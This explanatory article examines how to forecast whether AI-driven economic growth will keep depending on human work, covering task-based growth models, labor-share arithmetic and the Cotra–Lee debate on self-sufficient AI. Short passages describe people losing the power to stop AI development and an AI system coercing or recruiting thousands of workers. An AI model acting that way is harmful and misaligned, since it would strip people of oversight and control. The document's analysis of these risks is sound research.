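# Forecasting large economic effects from AI that keeps depending on people

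## The two outcomes and why they are hard to tell apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make economies grow much faster than in the past, whether or not people remain necessary. Human-dependent growth is growth well above historical rates in which some human work stays essential, so output would fall sharply without it. Autonomous takeoff is accelerating growth in which AI systems and machines can produce, improve and direct themselves without human work. Published forecasts range from growth barely above the historical rate to world output doubling every few years, but the growth rate alone is not enough to tell which outcome is behind it.

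In a hypothetical country with human-dependent growth, output rises by 8 percent a year, doubling about every nine years. AI systems write nearly all the software, draft the contracts and propose thousands of new drugs. People choose which diseases to work on, run the clinical trials, inspect the bridges and repair the power stations. If everyone stayed at home for a month, the trials would halt, broken equipment would stay broken, and output would fall to a small fraction of its former level, however good the software was.

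In a hypothetical country in autonomous takeoff, robots mine ore, build factories and assemble more robots. AI systems design the next generation of chips and AI systems, decide where to invest, and repair whatever breaks. Output grows by 10 percent in one year, 20 percent the next and 40 percent the year after. People may live well, and many may still have jobs. But if they all stopped working, the mines and factories would keep running and growth would hardly change.

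### Basic economic terms

Economists who study automation treat production as a bundle of tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can do. A translation agency's tasks include finding clients, translating texts, checking the results and sending invoices. Automation means that AI does a task alone, such as when a client uploads a manual and gets back a German version that no translator has seen. Augmentation means that AI helps a person do the task, such as when a translator corrects machine drafts and finishes 6,000 words a day instead of 2,000. The same software can be used for both.

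The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive, and the capital share is the rest. Suppose a bakery earns $100 a day after paying for flour and other supplies. If the workers receive $60 and the owners of the ovens and the building keep $40, the labor share is 60 percent. Pay can rise even when the labor share falls. If the bakery's daily income rises to $400 while the labor share drops to 30 percent, the same workers receive $120, twice as much as before.

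Two measures of productivity appear throughout the literature. Labor productivity is output per hour of work, and it rises when a bakery buys a second oven, even if nobody has learned a better way to bake. Total factor productivity growth is the growth in output that increases in labor and capital don't explain. If the bakery uses 3 percent more of both and bakes 5 percent more bread, its total factor productivity has risen by about 2 percent.

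A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity lit homes, then let factories put a separate motor on each machine, and later made refrigerators and computers possible. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI appears to have all three characteristics. That would make it important for growth over many years, but would not settle whether people stay necessary. Electricity, for example, transformed production while people remained essential to it.

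*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30 percent a year. At that rate output doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent, which is roughly the recent pace. Other economists use "explosive" for growth whose rate keeps rising, whatever its level. An economy whose growth rate rises from 2 percent to 3 and then to 4 fits that second definition but is still far below Davidson's threshold.

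### The two regularities

Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to multiply income almost twentyfold. Electrification and the computer both arrived during that period, and neither permanently changed the long-run rate. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones uses the term "weak links" for essential tasks like this, which improve slowly and so limit total output.

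The other regularity is a roughly stable labor share. The economist Nicholas Kaldor identified both regularities in 1957, and economists call them the Kaldor facts. Trammell and Korinek explain how the two fit together in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of the theory. Machines accumulate as output grows, because people invest part of what they produce. The number of workers does not grow in the same way, so labor is the scarcer input and limits production. Inventors therefore profit most from technology that makes each worker more productive. When most progress takes this form, capital and the effective supply of labor grow at the same pace, and each receives about the same share of income as before.

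Either pattern could change. Growth in world output has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years. By Davidson's account, it took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. AI systems that could do people's work, including research, might restore the loop, because an economy can use extra output to build more of them. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. The evidence on growth in the distant past is much weaker than the evidence for the steady 2 percent.

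### Machines that replicate and machines that improve

Trammell and Korinek distinguish two ways AI might break these patterns. It could automate production, so that machines can make more machines (self-replication). It could also automate research and development, so that machines can make better technology, including better machines (self-improvement).

Replication alone can speed up growth. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, 60 by people and 40 by machines that could do any of the people's work. If the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, while their design and people's output stay the same, total output grows by 12 percent in the first year and by about 26 percent in the tenth. By then the machines produce about 550 units and people still produce 60, so the labor share has fallen from 60 percent to about 10. Growth speeds up further if the machines also get better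 at building machines.

The effects of self-improvement are less certain. In a standard model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(−β) × R^λ, where A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once machines do the research, better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies with A^(λ−β), so growth keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller.

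The evidence on this is mixed. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third for the whole economy. With a constant population, that is too low for automated research alone to sustain even steady exponential growth. The figures for semiconductors (about 5) and AI software (above 1) are high enough, but they don't account for the contribution of discoveries in other fields, so they may be too high. Even a temporary burst of research could matter a great deal if it led sooner to machines that replace people in production.

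How fast growth is and whether it depends on people are also separate questions. If λ exceeds β, technology could drive explosive growth, meaning growth that keeps accelerating, even while production always requires labor. That growth would still be human-dependent. Autonomous takeoff requires machines that replicate, improve and direct themselves without people, and the models contain no variable for who chooses the goals.

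### The position in late 2026

AI agents, which carry out many-step work on a computer, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The nonprofit METR measures how hard a task agents can manage, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours of human working time are unreliable. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have answers a computer can check, which is untrue of most jobs. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measured US growth shows no clear break from its earlier trend. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports annualized output growth of 4.3 percent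 for that quarter, but the rate had been 2.2 percent in the quarter before and 0.2 percent at the end of 2025. Output per hour has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 2.2 percent since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

### Why the early statistics look alike

Under both outcomes, AI first takes over the tasks it can already do cheaply. Output rises because workers no longer spend time on those tasks. Some income moves from the people who did them to the owners of software, chips and data centers, so the labor share tends to fall. The outcomes differ in whether some of the remaining tasks always need people. If they do, human work becomes the scarce input, and the labor share may stop falling or recover. If machines can eventually do them all, the labor share keeps falling. For the first several years,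 though, both imagined countries might report that growth had risen from 2 to 4 percent and the labor share had fallen from 60 to 55 percent. Their growth paths can provably coincide for decades.

Other causes make the two outcomes even harder to tell apart. Building data centers adds to demand whether or not the AI inside them ever replaces anyone. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction boom had raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the estimate to about 0.6 percent. Furman also saw signs that AI had raised productivity, but called them "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues likewise found small effects so far and traced the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes older than generative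 AI. The Bureau's measure of the labor share for US businesses is at its lowest since 1947, but Trammell and Korinek attribute the modest shifts toward capital up to 2025 to forces other than AI.

A steady labor share would not be conclusive either. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines build all the machines, while consumer goods still need workers, who receive a fixed share of the income from those goods. If that share were 60 percent and the stock of machines grew by 30 percent a year, consumption would grow by about 12 percent a year and the labor share would stay the same. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on an exact balance between labor and capital, but it shows that a large change in what machines can do may not show up in income data.

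A takeoff could also be approaching while economic statistics look normal. If AI speeds up AI research inside a few companies first, capabilities could advance a long way before factories, wages or national output respond. Trammell and Korinek note that, under this theory, the usual economic indicators would give little warning. The absence of a visible break in those indicators in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the theory, and no evidence for it. To tell the two outcomes apart, a forecaster needs to know what would happen if particular people stopped working, which national accounts do not record.

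### What depends on the difference

As long as people remain essential, automation tends to raise average wages. In the task model that Trammell and Korinek review, each time machines take over half of the tasks that only people could do, the same workforce can put twice as much labor into each remaining task. If machines are plentiful, an extra worker then adds more to output than before. Individual workers can still lose out, particularly if they cannot learn the skills the remaining tasks require.

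Once machines can do everything, the effect on wages becomes uncertain. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their starting level once investment catches up. If their skills differ somewhat, both sides can gain from trade, and total pay rises. But wages can also fall, for instance when land or another natural resource is in fixed supply and technology improves only the machines. In a calibrated model they cite, by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the transition and then drop to a low level. Rising pay early on is therefore compatible with either outcome.

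Workers' bargaining power depends more on how much others need their work than on how much they are paid. A strike puts pressure on an employer because production suffers when the strikers leave. After full automation, people might keep well-paid work where customers like to deal with a person; Korinek suggests childcare, sports and religious services. Those workers could withhold their own services, but they could not halt the mines, power stations or chip factories. A government whose revenue no longer depended on its citizens' work would also have less reason to heed a threat to strike.

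Dependence on people also affects whether they can stop or redirect AI development. If technicians have to keep the data centers running and engineers have to approve each new chip design, they can interrupt development by refusing. That power may be hard to use, since it takes many people acting together, often against their own short-term interest. In an autonomous takeoff, people would lose it and have to rely on legal authority, technical controls built beforehand, or AI systems that accept correction. Continued dependence would not make AI safe, however. Jones observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because someone who misuses a capable system may need to break only one link to do great damage.

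## Stating the question so that it can be answered

The claim that AI will never stop depending on people could be disproved but never confirmed. If people are still essential in 2040, someone who expects an autonomous takeoff can say it will come in 2050. A forecast needs a deadline, an observable outcome, and a probability. For example, forecasters can assign different probabilities to the statement "By the end of 2035, AI systems will be able to maintain and expand their own industrial base without human work," which has a deadline and an outcome.

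The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the 2035 event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 55 percent scores 0.30 and one who gave it 5 percent scores 0.0025. If it does, they score 0.20 and 0.90.

Forecasters also need questions that resolve sooner, because a single score after nine years is not much use. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that by the end of the year the best AI agents would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March the estimated task length had already risen from about five hours to about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the software forecasts much too conservative.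 Cotra could notice the problem this early because the prediction was specific.

Vague terms can also hide disagreement. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a conference panel where about seven of ten speakers expected AI that "can do everything humans can do" by 2030, and eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra pressed some of them, they said AI with those abilities more or less existed already.

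Forecasts with several steps are easier to judge when each step is a separate question, conditional on the earlier ones. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then accelerate. Someone might give full automation by 2030 a 60 percent chance, and acceleration a 30 percent chance if that happens. The chance of both is then 18 percent, and a critic can see which estimate to dispute.

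### Four kinds of dependence

An economy can depend on people to choose goals, check results, do physical work, and give legal or social permission. The test for each kind of dependence is how far output would fall if the people who do that work stopped. The answer depends on which people stop, for how long, and what counts as output. In this test, people stop working but keep spending, because otherwise most goods would have no buyers.

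If a company used AI to develop drugs and the people who choose its goals left, the AI systems could finish the projects already under way, and output might hold up for years. The test therefore has to cover projects that begin after those people leave, and count only drugs that patients and doctors want. If the people who check results left instead, the number of new drugs might rise at first, because nobody would reject the bad ones. The right measure in that case is the number of drugs that work.

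Dependence on people is easier to test in physical work. If the laboratory technicians and the nurses who give the trial doses stayed at home, the trials would stop within days unless robots could replace them. In a data center, a week-long test would miss the effect because spare machines can cover for broken ones until the spares run out.

The permission test has two versions, one with the legal requirement in force and one with it suspended. Suppose the law requires a doctor to sign off on each trial. With the rule in force, removing the doctors stops the trials, even if their signatures add nothing to quality. If the trials would run just as well without doctors once the rule was suspended, the dependence is legal, and lawmakers could end it. If the trials would go wrong, the doctors were also checking results. Output depends on people if it falls sharply in any one of the four tests,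 so AI that can replace people only in checking has not ended the dependence.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra, who now works at METR, built a scale from this kind of test in *Six milestones for AI automation*, an April 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence. In every major sector so far, removing all the people would cut output by 100 percent. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but they would produce nothing without people to run them. Without the machines, farmers would lose well over 90 percent of their yields. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because most of the output requires both people and machines.

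Adequacy is the point where machines can first produce something without people, however little. Parity is the point where removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people. Supremacy is the point where output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer. The figures below show monthly research progress at a hypothetical AI company, with the normal rate set at 100.

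| Stage | People and AI | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 1 |

Even at parity, this company would lose 70 percent of its progress without people, so its growth would still depend on them. Cotra defines full automation as losing less than 25 percent, which is somewhat beyond parity. She calls the figure arbitrary and warns that changing the definition can double or triple a forecast of a few years. AI may also reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

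Cotra gets six milestones by applying the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, their equipment and power plants. In April she expected AI research to reach adequacy, parity and supremacy in roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031. She thought that AI research would probably stop within weeks without people.

In her account, production would follow mainly as companies used AI in more places and built enough robots and other machinery for it to control. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she expected AI to outperform every human expert at remote work in the early 2030s. AI might then run its own production chain within another year or two. These dates may already be outdated. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued in November that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration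 compounds.

### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra's January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI systems would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build new power stations. Eventually they would need new science to get around shortages. Self-sufficiency is more demanding than production adequacy, since machines that made chips more slowly than the old chips wore out would be adequate but not self-sufficient.

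The definition covers deployment as well as ability. If AI could run every power station but people still ran most of them, the AI might not survive a sudden loss of the people. Cotra considers covering deployment an advantage, because it exposes a real disagreement about how fast companies would hand work over to AI. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

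Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not by early 2036. She put the chance by the end of 2026 at 2.5 percent. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether the milestone has been reached, with robots doing most of the work and people doing the rest, which may or may not be essential.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

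Lee bases his argument on machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's sidewalk robots deliver lunches at a university and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins held them back. He expects humanoid robots to be even harder to deploy widely, because their hands lack a human's sense of touch and their parts wear out quickly. He thinks that even after a good prototype exists, building the 100 million to 1 billion robots needed would take 10 to 20 years.

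Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If AI learned to control existing bodies well, the remaining problem would be that there are too few of them. She estimates that manufacturers make about 10,000 humanoids a year. If production doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 10 million a year, and about 20 million would have been built in total. That fits Cotra's view that an AI civilization would need millions of bodies, but it is well below Lee's figure. Steady doubling is also a generous assumption. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* notes that fast growth is easier from a tiny base, and that most current buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

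They also disagree about the last few percent of the work. Lee expects specialized robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, leaving people to carry parts, make repairs and climb telephone poles. These tasks are spread across many places, so a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. He thinks AI might be able to run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before it is fully self-sufficient, but it would still need tens of millions of people. Cotra finds it plausible that it would need only thousands. The number matters for safety because an AI system could more easily coerce or recruit a few thousand people than tens of millions.

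Chip factories rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, Lee says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chips are so profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

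The profit motive is a good answer for chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply. The moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is a weaker answer for the thousands of suppliers behind them. For those suppliers, Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots, a technology Lee doubts. Her ten-year forecast therefore depends heavily on robotics, unless AI invents an alternative, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves. Cotra won't rule that out, but Lee thinks it could take decades.

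Lee would forecast earlier dates if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots grew rapidly, even if their hands were poor. Cotra would forecast later dates if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants someone to map the whole AI production chain and track how many people it needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today.

### What existing forecasts measure

Most published forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times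 the cost of human labor.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians (80 percent times 50 percent) gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so they think AGI becomes more likely than not only after that date.

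A system could meet this definition while people remained essential. The definition excludes physical work and up to a tenth of the non-physical tasks in each occupation, any of which could be a weak link. A system that costs five times as much as a worker might replace few workers. The definition also doesn't require that anyone allow the system to act alone.

The answer also depends on a panel's vote. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would choose each of several scenarios for 2030, but reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" progress, which is different from a 23 percent chance that rapid progress happens. The Institute later corrected the error, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

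The share of tasks that AI can do is also a poor measure of dependence on people. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets research output equal to (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ, where L is human labor, f is the share of tasks AI has automated, C is computing power, and α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute. When f reaches 0.99, the same staff can put 100 times as much labor into each remaining task. But research in the model still depends completely on people, because if the staff leave, L and output both fall to zero.

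Measures of speed also don't show whether the work still depends on people. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at AI capabilities advancing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra believes the company has already crossed it, but a laboratory could double its speed and still be unable to continue without its staff.

One existing forecast is for a milestone close to Cotra's parity. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI reaches the level of a superhuman researcher roughly when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. They expect this in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. But the milestone covers only research, and a company could prefer the AI researchers while still losing a great deal without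 people.

### Three questions for 2030

The following questions apply the removal test to research, physical work and permission.

1. If an AI company runs a research program for 180 days without its technical staff, and an outside evaluator publishes the results before January 1, 2031, will progress have slowed by less than 25 percent?
2. Before January 1, 2031, will a commercial chip factory run for 180 days with nobody operating, adjusting or repairing its equipment, on site or remotely, and produce at least half its normal number of usable wafers in the last 90 days?
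3. Before January 1, 2031, will the medicines regulator of the United States, the European Union or Japan approve a new drug without requiring any person to certify the trial results?

The research question uses Cotra's 25 percent threshold. The evaluator could measure progress with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. Cotra reported in January that the top score was rising by 15.5 points a year. At that pace, a company would normally gain about 7.6 points in 180 days, so it would need to gain at least 5.7 without its staff to meet the threshold. A one-month trial would be too short because the normal gain would be only 1.3 points. Executives may set the program's goal at the start, so the trial is weak evidence about dependence on people to choose goals. If no company runs a trial, the question is void, because a missing trial is not evidence that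 people are essential.

An independent auditor's report would settle the factory question, based on production records and logs of who entered the site or connected to the equipment. Output from the first 90 days doesn't count, because a wafer can take about three months to finish and people would have started the early ones. The regulator's published approval documents would settle the drug question, and one approval is enough. A "no" would mean that the law still required a person, whether or not that person improved the result.

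A looser version of the factory question might read, "Will a major chipmaker operate a fully automated factory by 2030?" Suppose a chipmaker announces one that year. Robots carry every wafer and software schedules every step, so newspapers call the factory fully automated and the question resolves yes. But 300 technicians still repair the machines at night, and engineers in another city adjust the settings. If they all stopped work, production would end within two weeks, so under the stricter wording the question correctly resolves no.

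A rule that nobody may enter the building would cause the opposite mistake. If the law required a fire-safety officer on site, the question would resolve no even if machines did all the work. The stricter wording avoids this by excluding only people who operate, adjust or repair the equipment.

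## Calculating how much growth is possible while people stay essential

An economy can grow a great deal while some of its work still needs people. How much it can grow depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. A builder with unlimited bricks and one electrician can finish only as many houses as the electrician can wire, but a café that runs short of soup can sell more sandwiches. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this flexibility and is low for the house and high for the café.

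### Output as a bundle of tasks

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a standard model in which either people or machines can do each task. The amount of task i done is Yᵢ = kᵢKᵢ + lᵢLᵢ, where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labor that firms assign to the task, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the amounts that one unit of each can do. Firms use whichever does the task at lower cost. They switch to a machine that works at a third of a person's speed once it costs less than a third as much as the person, so rising wages encourage automation.

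Total output combines the tasks:

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on reflect how important each task is. Economists call this a constant-elasticity bundle because σ stays the same whatever the amounts of each task.

Suppose a translation agency has two equally important tasks, translating and checking, and does 100 units of each, so output is also 100. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(0.5/T + 0.5/C), where T is the amount of translating and C the amount of checking. AI that translates ten times as much raises output to 182, and unlimited translation raises it only to 200. The checkers can look over more pages by reading each less closely, but that helps only up to a point. If they all leave, output falls to zero.

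The same pattern holds for any σ below 1, because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is then negative. A task's term in the formula shrinks toward zero as the task becomes plentiful, and the other terms still limit output. Every task is essential in the sense that output falls toward zero as the task becomes scarce, because its term then grows without limit.

At σ = 1, the agency's output becomes the square root of T × C. It still produces nothing without checkers, but ten times as much translation now raises output to 316. Output has no ceiling, because enough translation can make up for any shortage of checking as long as some checking is done. When σ is above 1, the agency can produce something even without checkers. At σ = 2, it would still produce 25.

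### The gain from unlimited automation

Suppose AI could do one group of tasks in unlimited quantity. To calculate the gain in total output, Jones and Tonetti need only σ and s, the group's share of today's costs. In a competitive market, s equals the group's part of the sum inside the brackets. Unlimited output reduces that part to zero and leaves 1 − s of the sum. Applying the outer exponent gives:

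new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti assume that AI automates half of everything workers do. Workers receive about two thirds of national income, so s is half of that, or one third.

| Tasks AI does without limit | Share of today's costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 percent | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
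| Cognitive work | 33 percent | +19% | +50% | +238% |

If σ is 0.3, unlimited software would therefore add less to output than one ordinary year of growth, and unlimited cognitive work would add about as much as nine ordinary years. (Jones and Tonetti report 18 percent for the cognitive case, but their formula gives 19.) The result is much more sensitive to σ when AI takes over a large share of the economy. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 more than doubles total output in the cognitive case but changes it little in the software case.

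The formula also assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle, because it holds the work on all other tasks fixed. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, those jobs would have twice as many workers. Output would then rise by 48 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 100 percent at σ = 0.5. Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the formula's lower figures are closer to the early effect, and these higher ones are closer to what retraining could eventually add.

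### When people keep the last 5 percent

Some work may need people for a very long time. Jones and Tonetti suggest as examples helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. If such tasks account for 5 percent of today's costs and AI does everything else without limit, output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 3.6 at σ = 0.3 and 20 at σ = 0.5.

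This would add about 6.6 or 16 percentage points to annual growth if it took 20 years, and about 2.6 or 6 if it took 50. Afterward, growth would slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining tasks. The speed of automation therefore determines how fast output rises toward the limit set by dependence on people.

These figures also assume that displaced workers stay idle. If everyone moved into the last 5 percent of tasks, each of those tasks would have about 13 times as much labor as before. Output would rise about 48-fold at σ = 0.3 and about 270-fold at σ = 0.5. Over 20 years, that is growth of 21 or 32 percent a year, the second above Davidson's 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. No real economy could automate without limit or retrain everyone so smoothly. Still, by this arithmetic, an economy that would stop without its people could grow explosively for two decades,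 so growth of 20 percent a year would not show that people had become unnecessary.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti simulate how the climb might unfold year by year. A fixed share of output pays for research, which adds to a stock of ideas. These ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better. Firms then hand more tasks to machines, output rises, and the economy can pay for more research, in a loop they call a flywheel.

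Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and take most of the other numbers from their accounting of past US growth. That accounting relies on ChatGPT's estimates that machines had taken over 33 percent of tasks by 1950 and 81 percent by 2023. One version of the simulation follows the private business sector, where machines' productivity at a given task has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. In both versions, people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

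Past data can't show whether machines will ever take over the last tasks, so Jones and Tonetti run each version with three endings. The table gives the long-run results for the private business version.

| Ending | Capital share | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3 percent of tasks | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5 percent a year |
| People's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36 percent | Rises very slowly toward 19 percent a year |
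| Machines take over every task | Rises to 100 percent | Accelerates without limit |

The capital share falls to zero in the first ending because machines do their tasks so cheaply that almost all spending goes to the tasks people still do. Workers end up with nearly all the income even though machines do 97 percent of the tasks.

In the private business version, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. The growth paths for the three endings are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Whether the last 3 percent of tasks need people starts to matter only after that, so no one could tell which ending was coming, even with perfect growth statistics for the whole 21st century.

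Growth is much faster in the computer version, exceeding 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaching 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as energy or land, would eventually limit growth. The simulated economy is also growing by 4.2 percent a year when it starts in 2020, about twice the actual rate. This version is better read as a scenario in which all machines begin to improve as quickly as computers have.

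The difference between the two versions comes from the strength of the flywheel, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ (phi). When total output rises by 1 percent, the resulting ideas and machines eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1, because each round of the loop is smaller than the last, and keeps accelerating if Φ is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in the private business version and 2.06 in the computer version.

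The slower version is therefore close to the threshold, and a small change in σ could push it over. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1−σ)) / g

Here p is the yearly improvement in people's productivity at their tasks, x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the growth of output. For private business, p is 0.5 percent, x is 1.7 percent and g is 3 percent. With σ at 0.3, these values give a Φ of about 1. Raising σ to 0.5 with the other values unchanged gives a Φ of 1.3.

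Even after Φ crosses the threshold, an explosion could still be decades or more away. According to another of their rough formulas, income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ−1) × initial growth rate) years. With Φ at 1.3 and growth at 2 percent, that is about 170 years. For the computer version, the formula gives 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40 because the remaining weak links slow the last stretch. Forecasts for the next few decades therefore depend more on how far Φ exceeds 1 than on whether it does.

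### Explosive growth after automating 13 percent of tasks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study similar loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* but set σ at 1. In a companion article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they report that growth becomes explosive once AI can do 13 percent of workers' tasks in every sector, including research. By explosive they mean that it keeps accelerating, whatever its current rate.

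Their model has two feedback loops that reinforce each other. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in chips that run more AI workers. In the technological loop, AI workers help design better chips and algorithms, so the same money buys more AI work. Progress in one field of research also makes other fields more productive.

Chip research alone shows how the threshold can be so low. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that each doubling of research effort eventually brings about five doublings in chip performance. Suppose AI does 20 percent of the tasks in chip research. At σ = 1, doubling the number of AI workers raises total research effort by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 percent. Because 1.15^5 is about 2, chip performance eventually doubles. The same spending can then run twice as many AI workers, and the loop can repeat. If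 AI does more than 20 percent of the tasks, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling. The other loops add to this one, so the threshold for the whole economy can be lower than 20 percent.

Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, and that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the long-run growth rate. In their most dramatic simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and the authors describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

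At the 13 percent threshold, people still do 87 percent of the work they did before. Because σ is 1, output would fall to zero if they all stopped. Explosive growth in the model therefore still depends on people, at least at first. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just over the threshold might take many decades to reach very high growth.

Setting σ at 1 removes the weak links, though. AI's share of research costs then stays the same however many AI workers there are, so each doubling of AI workers helps as much as the last. When σ is below 1, each doubling helps less than the one before. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening, because the growth of AI work itself weakens the loop.

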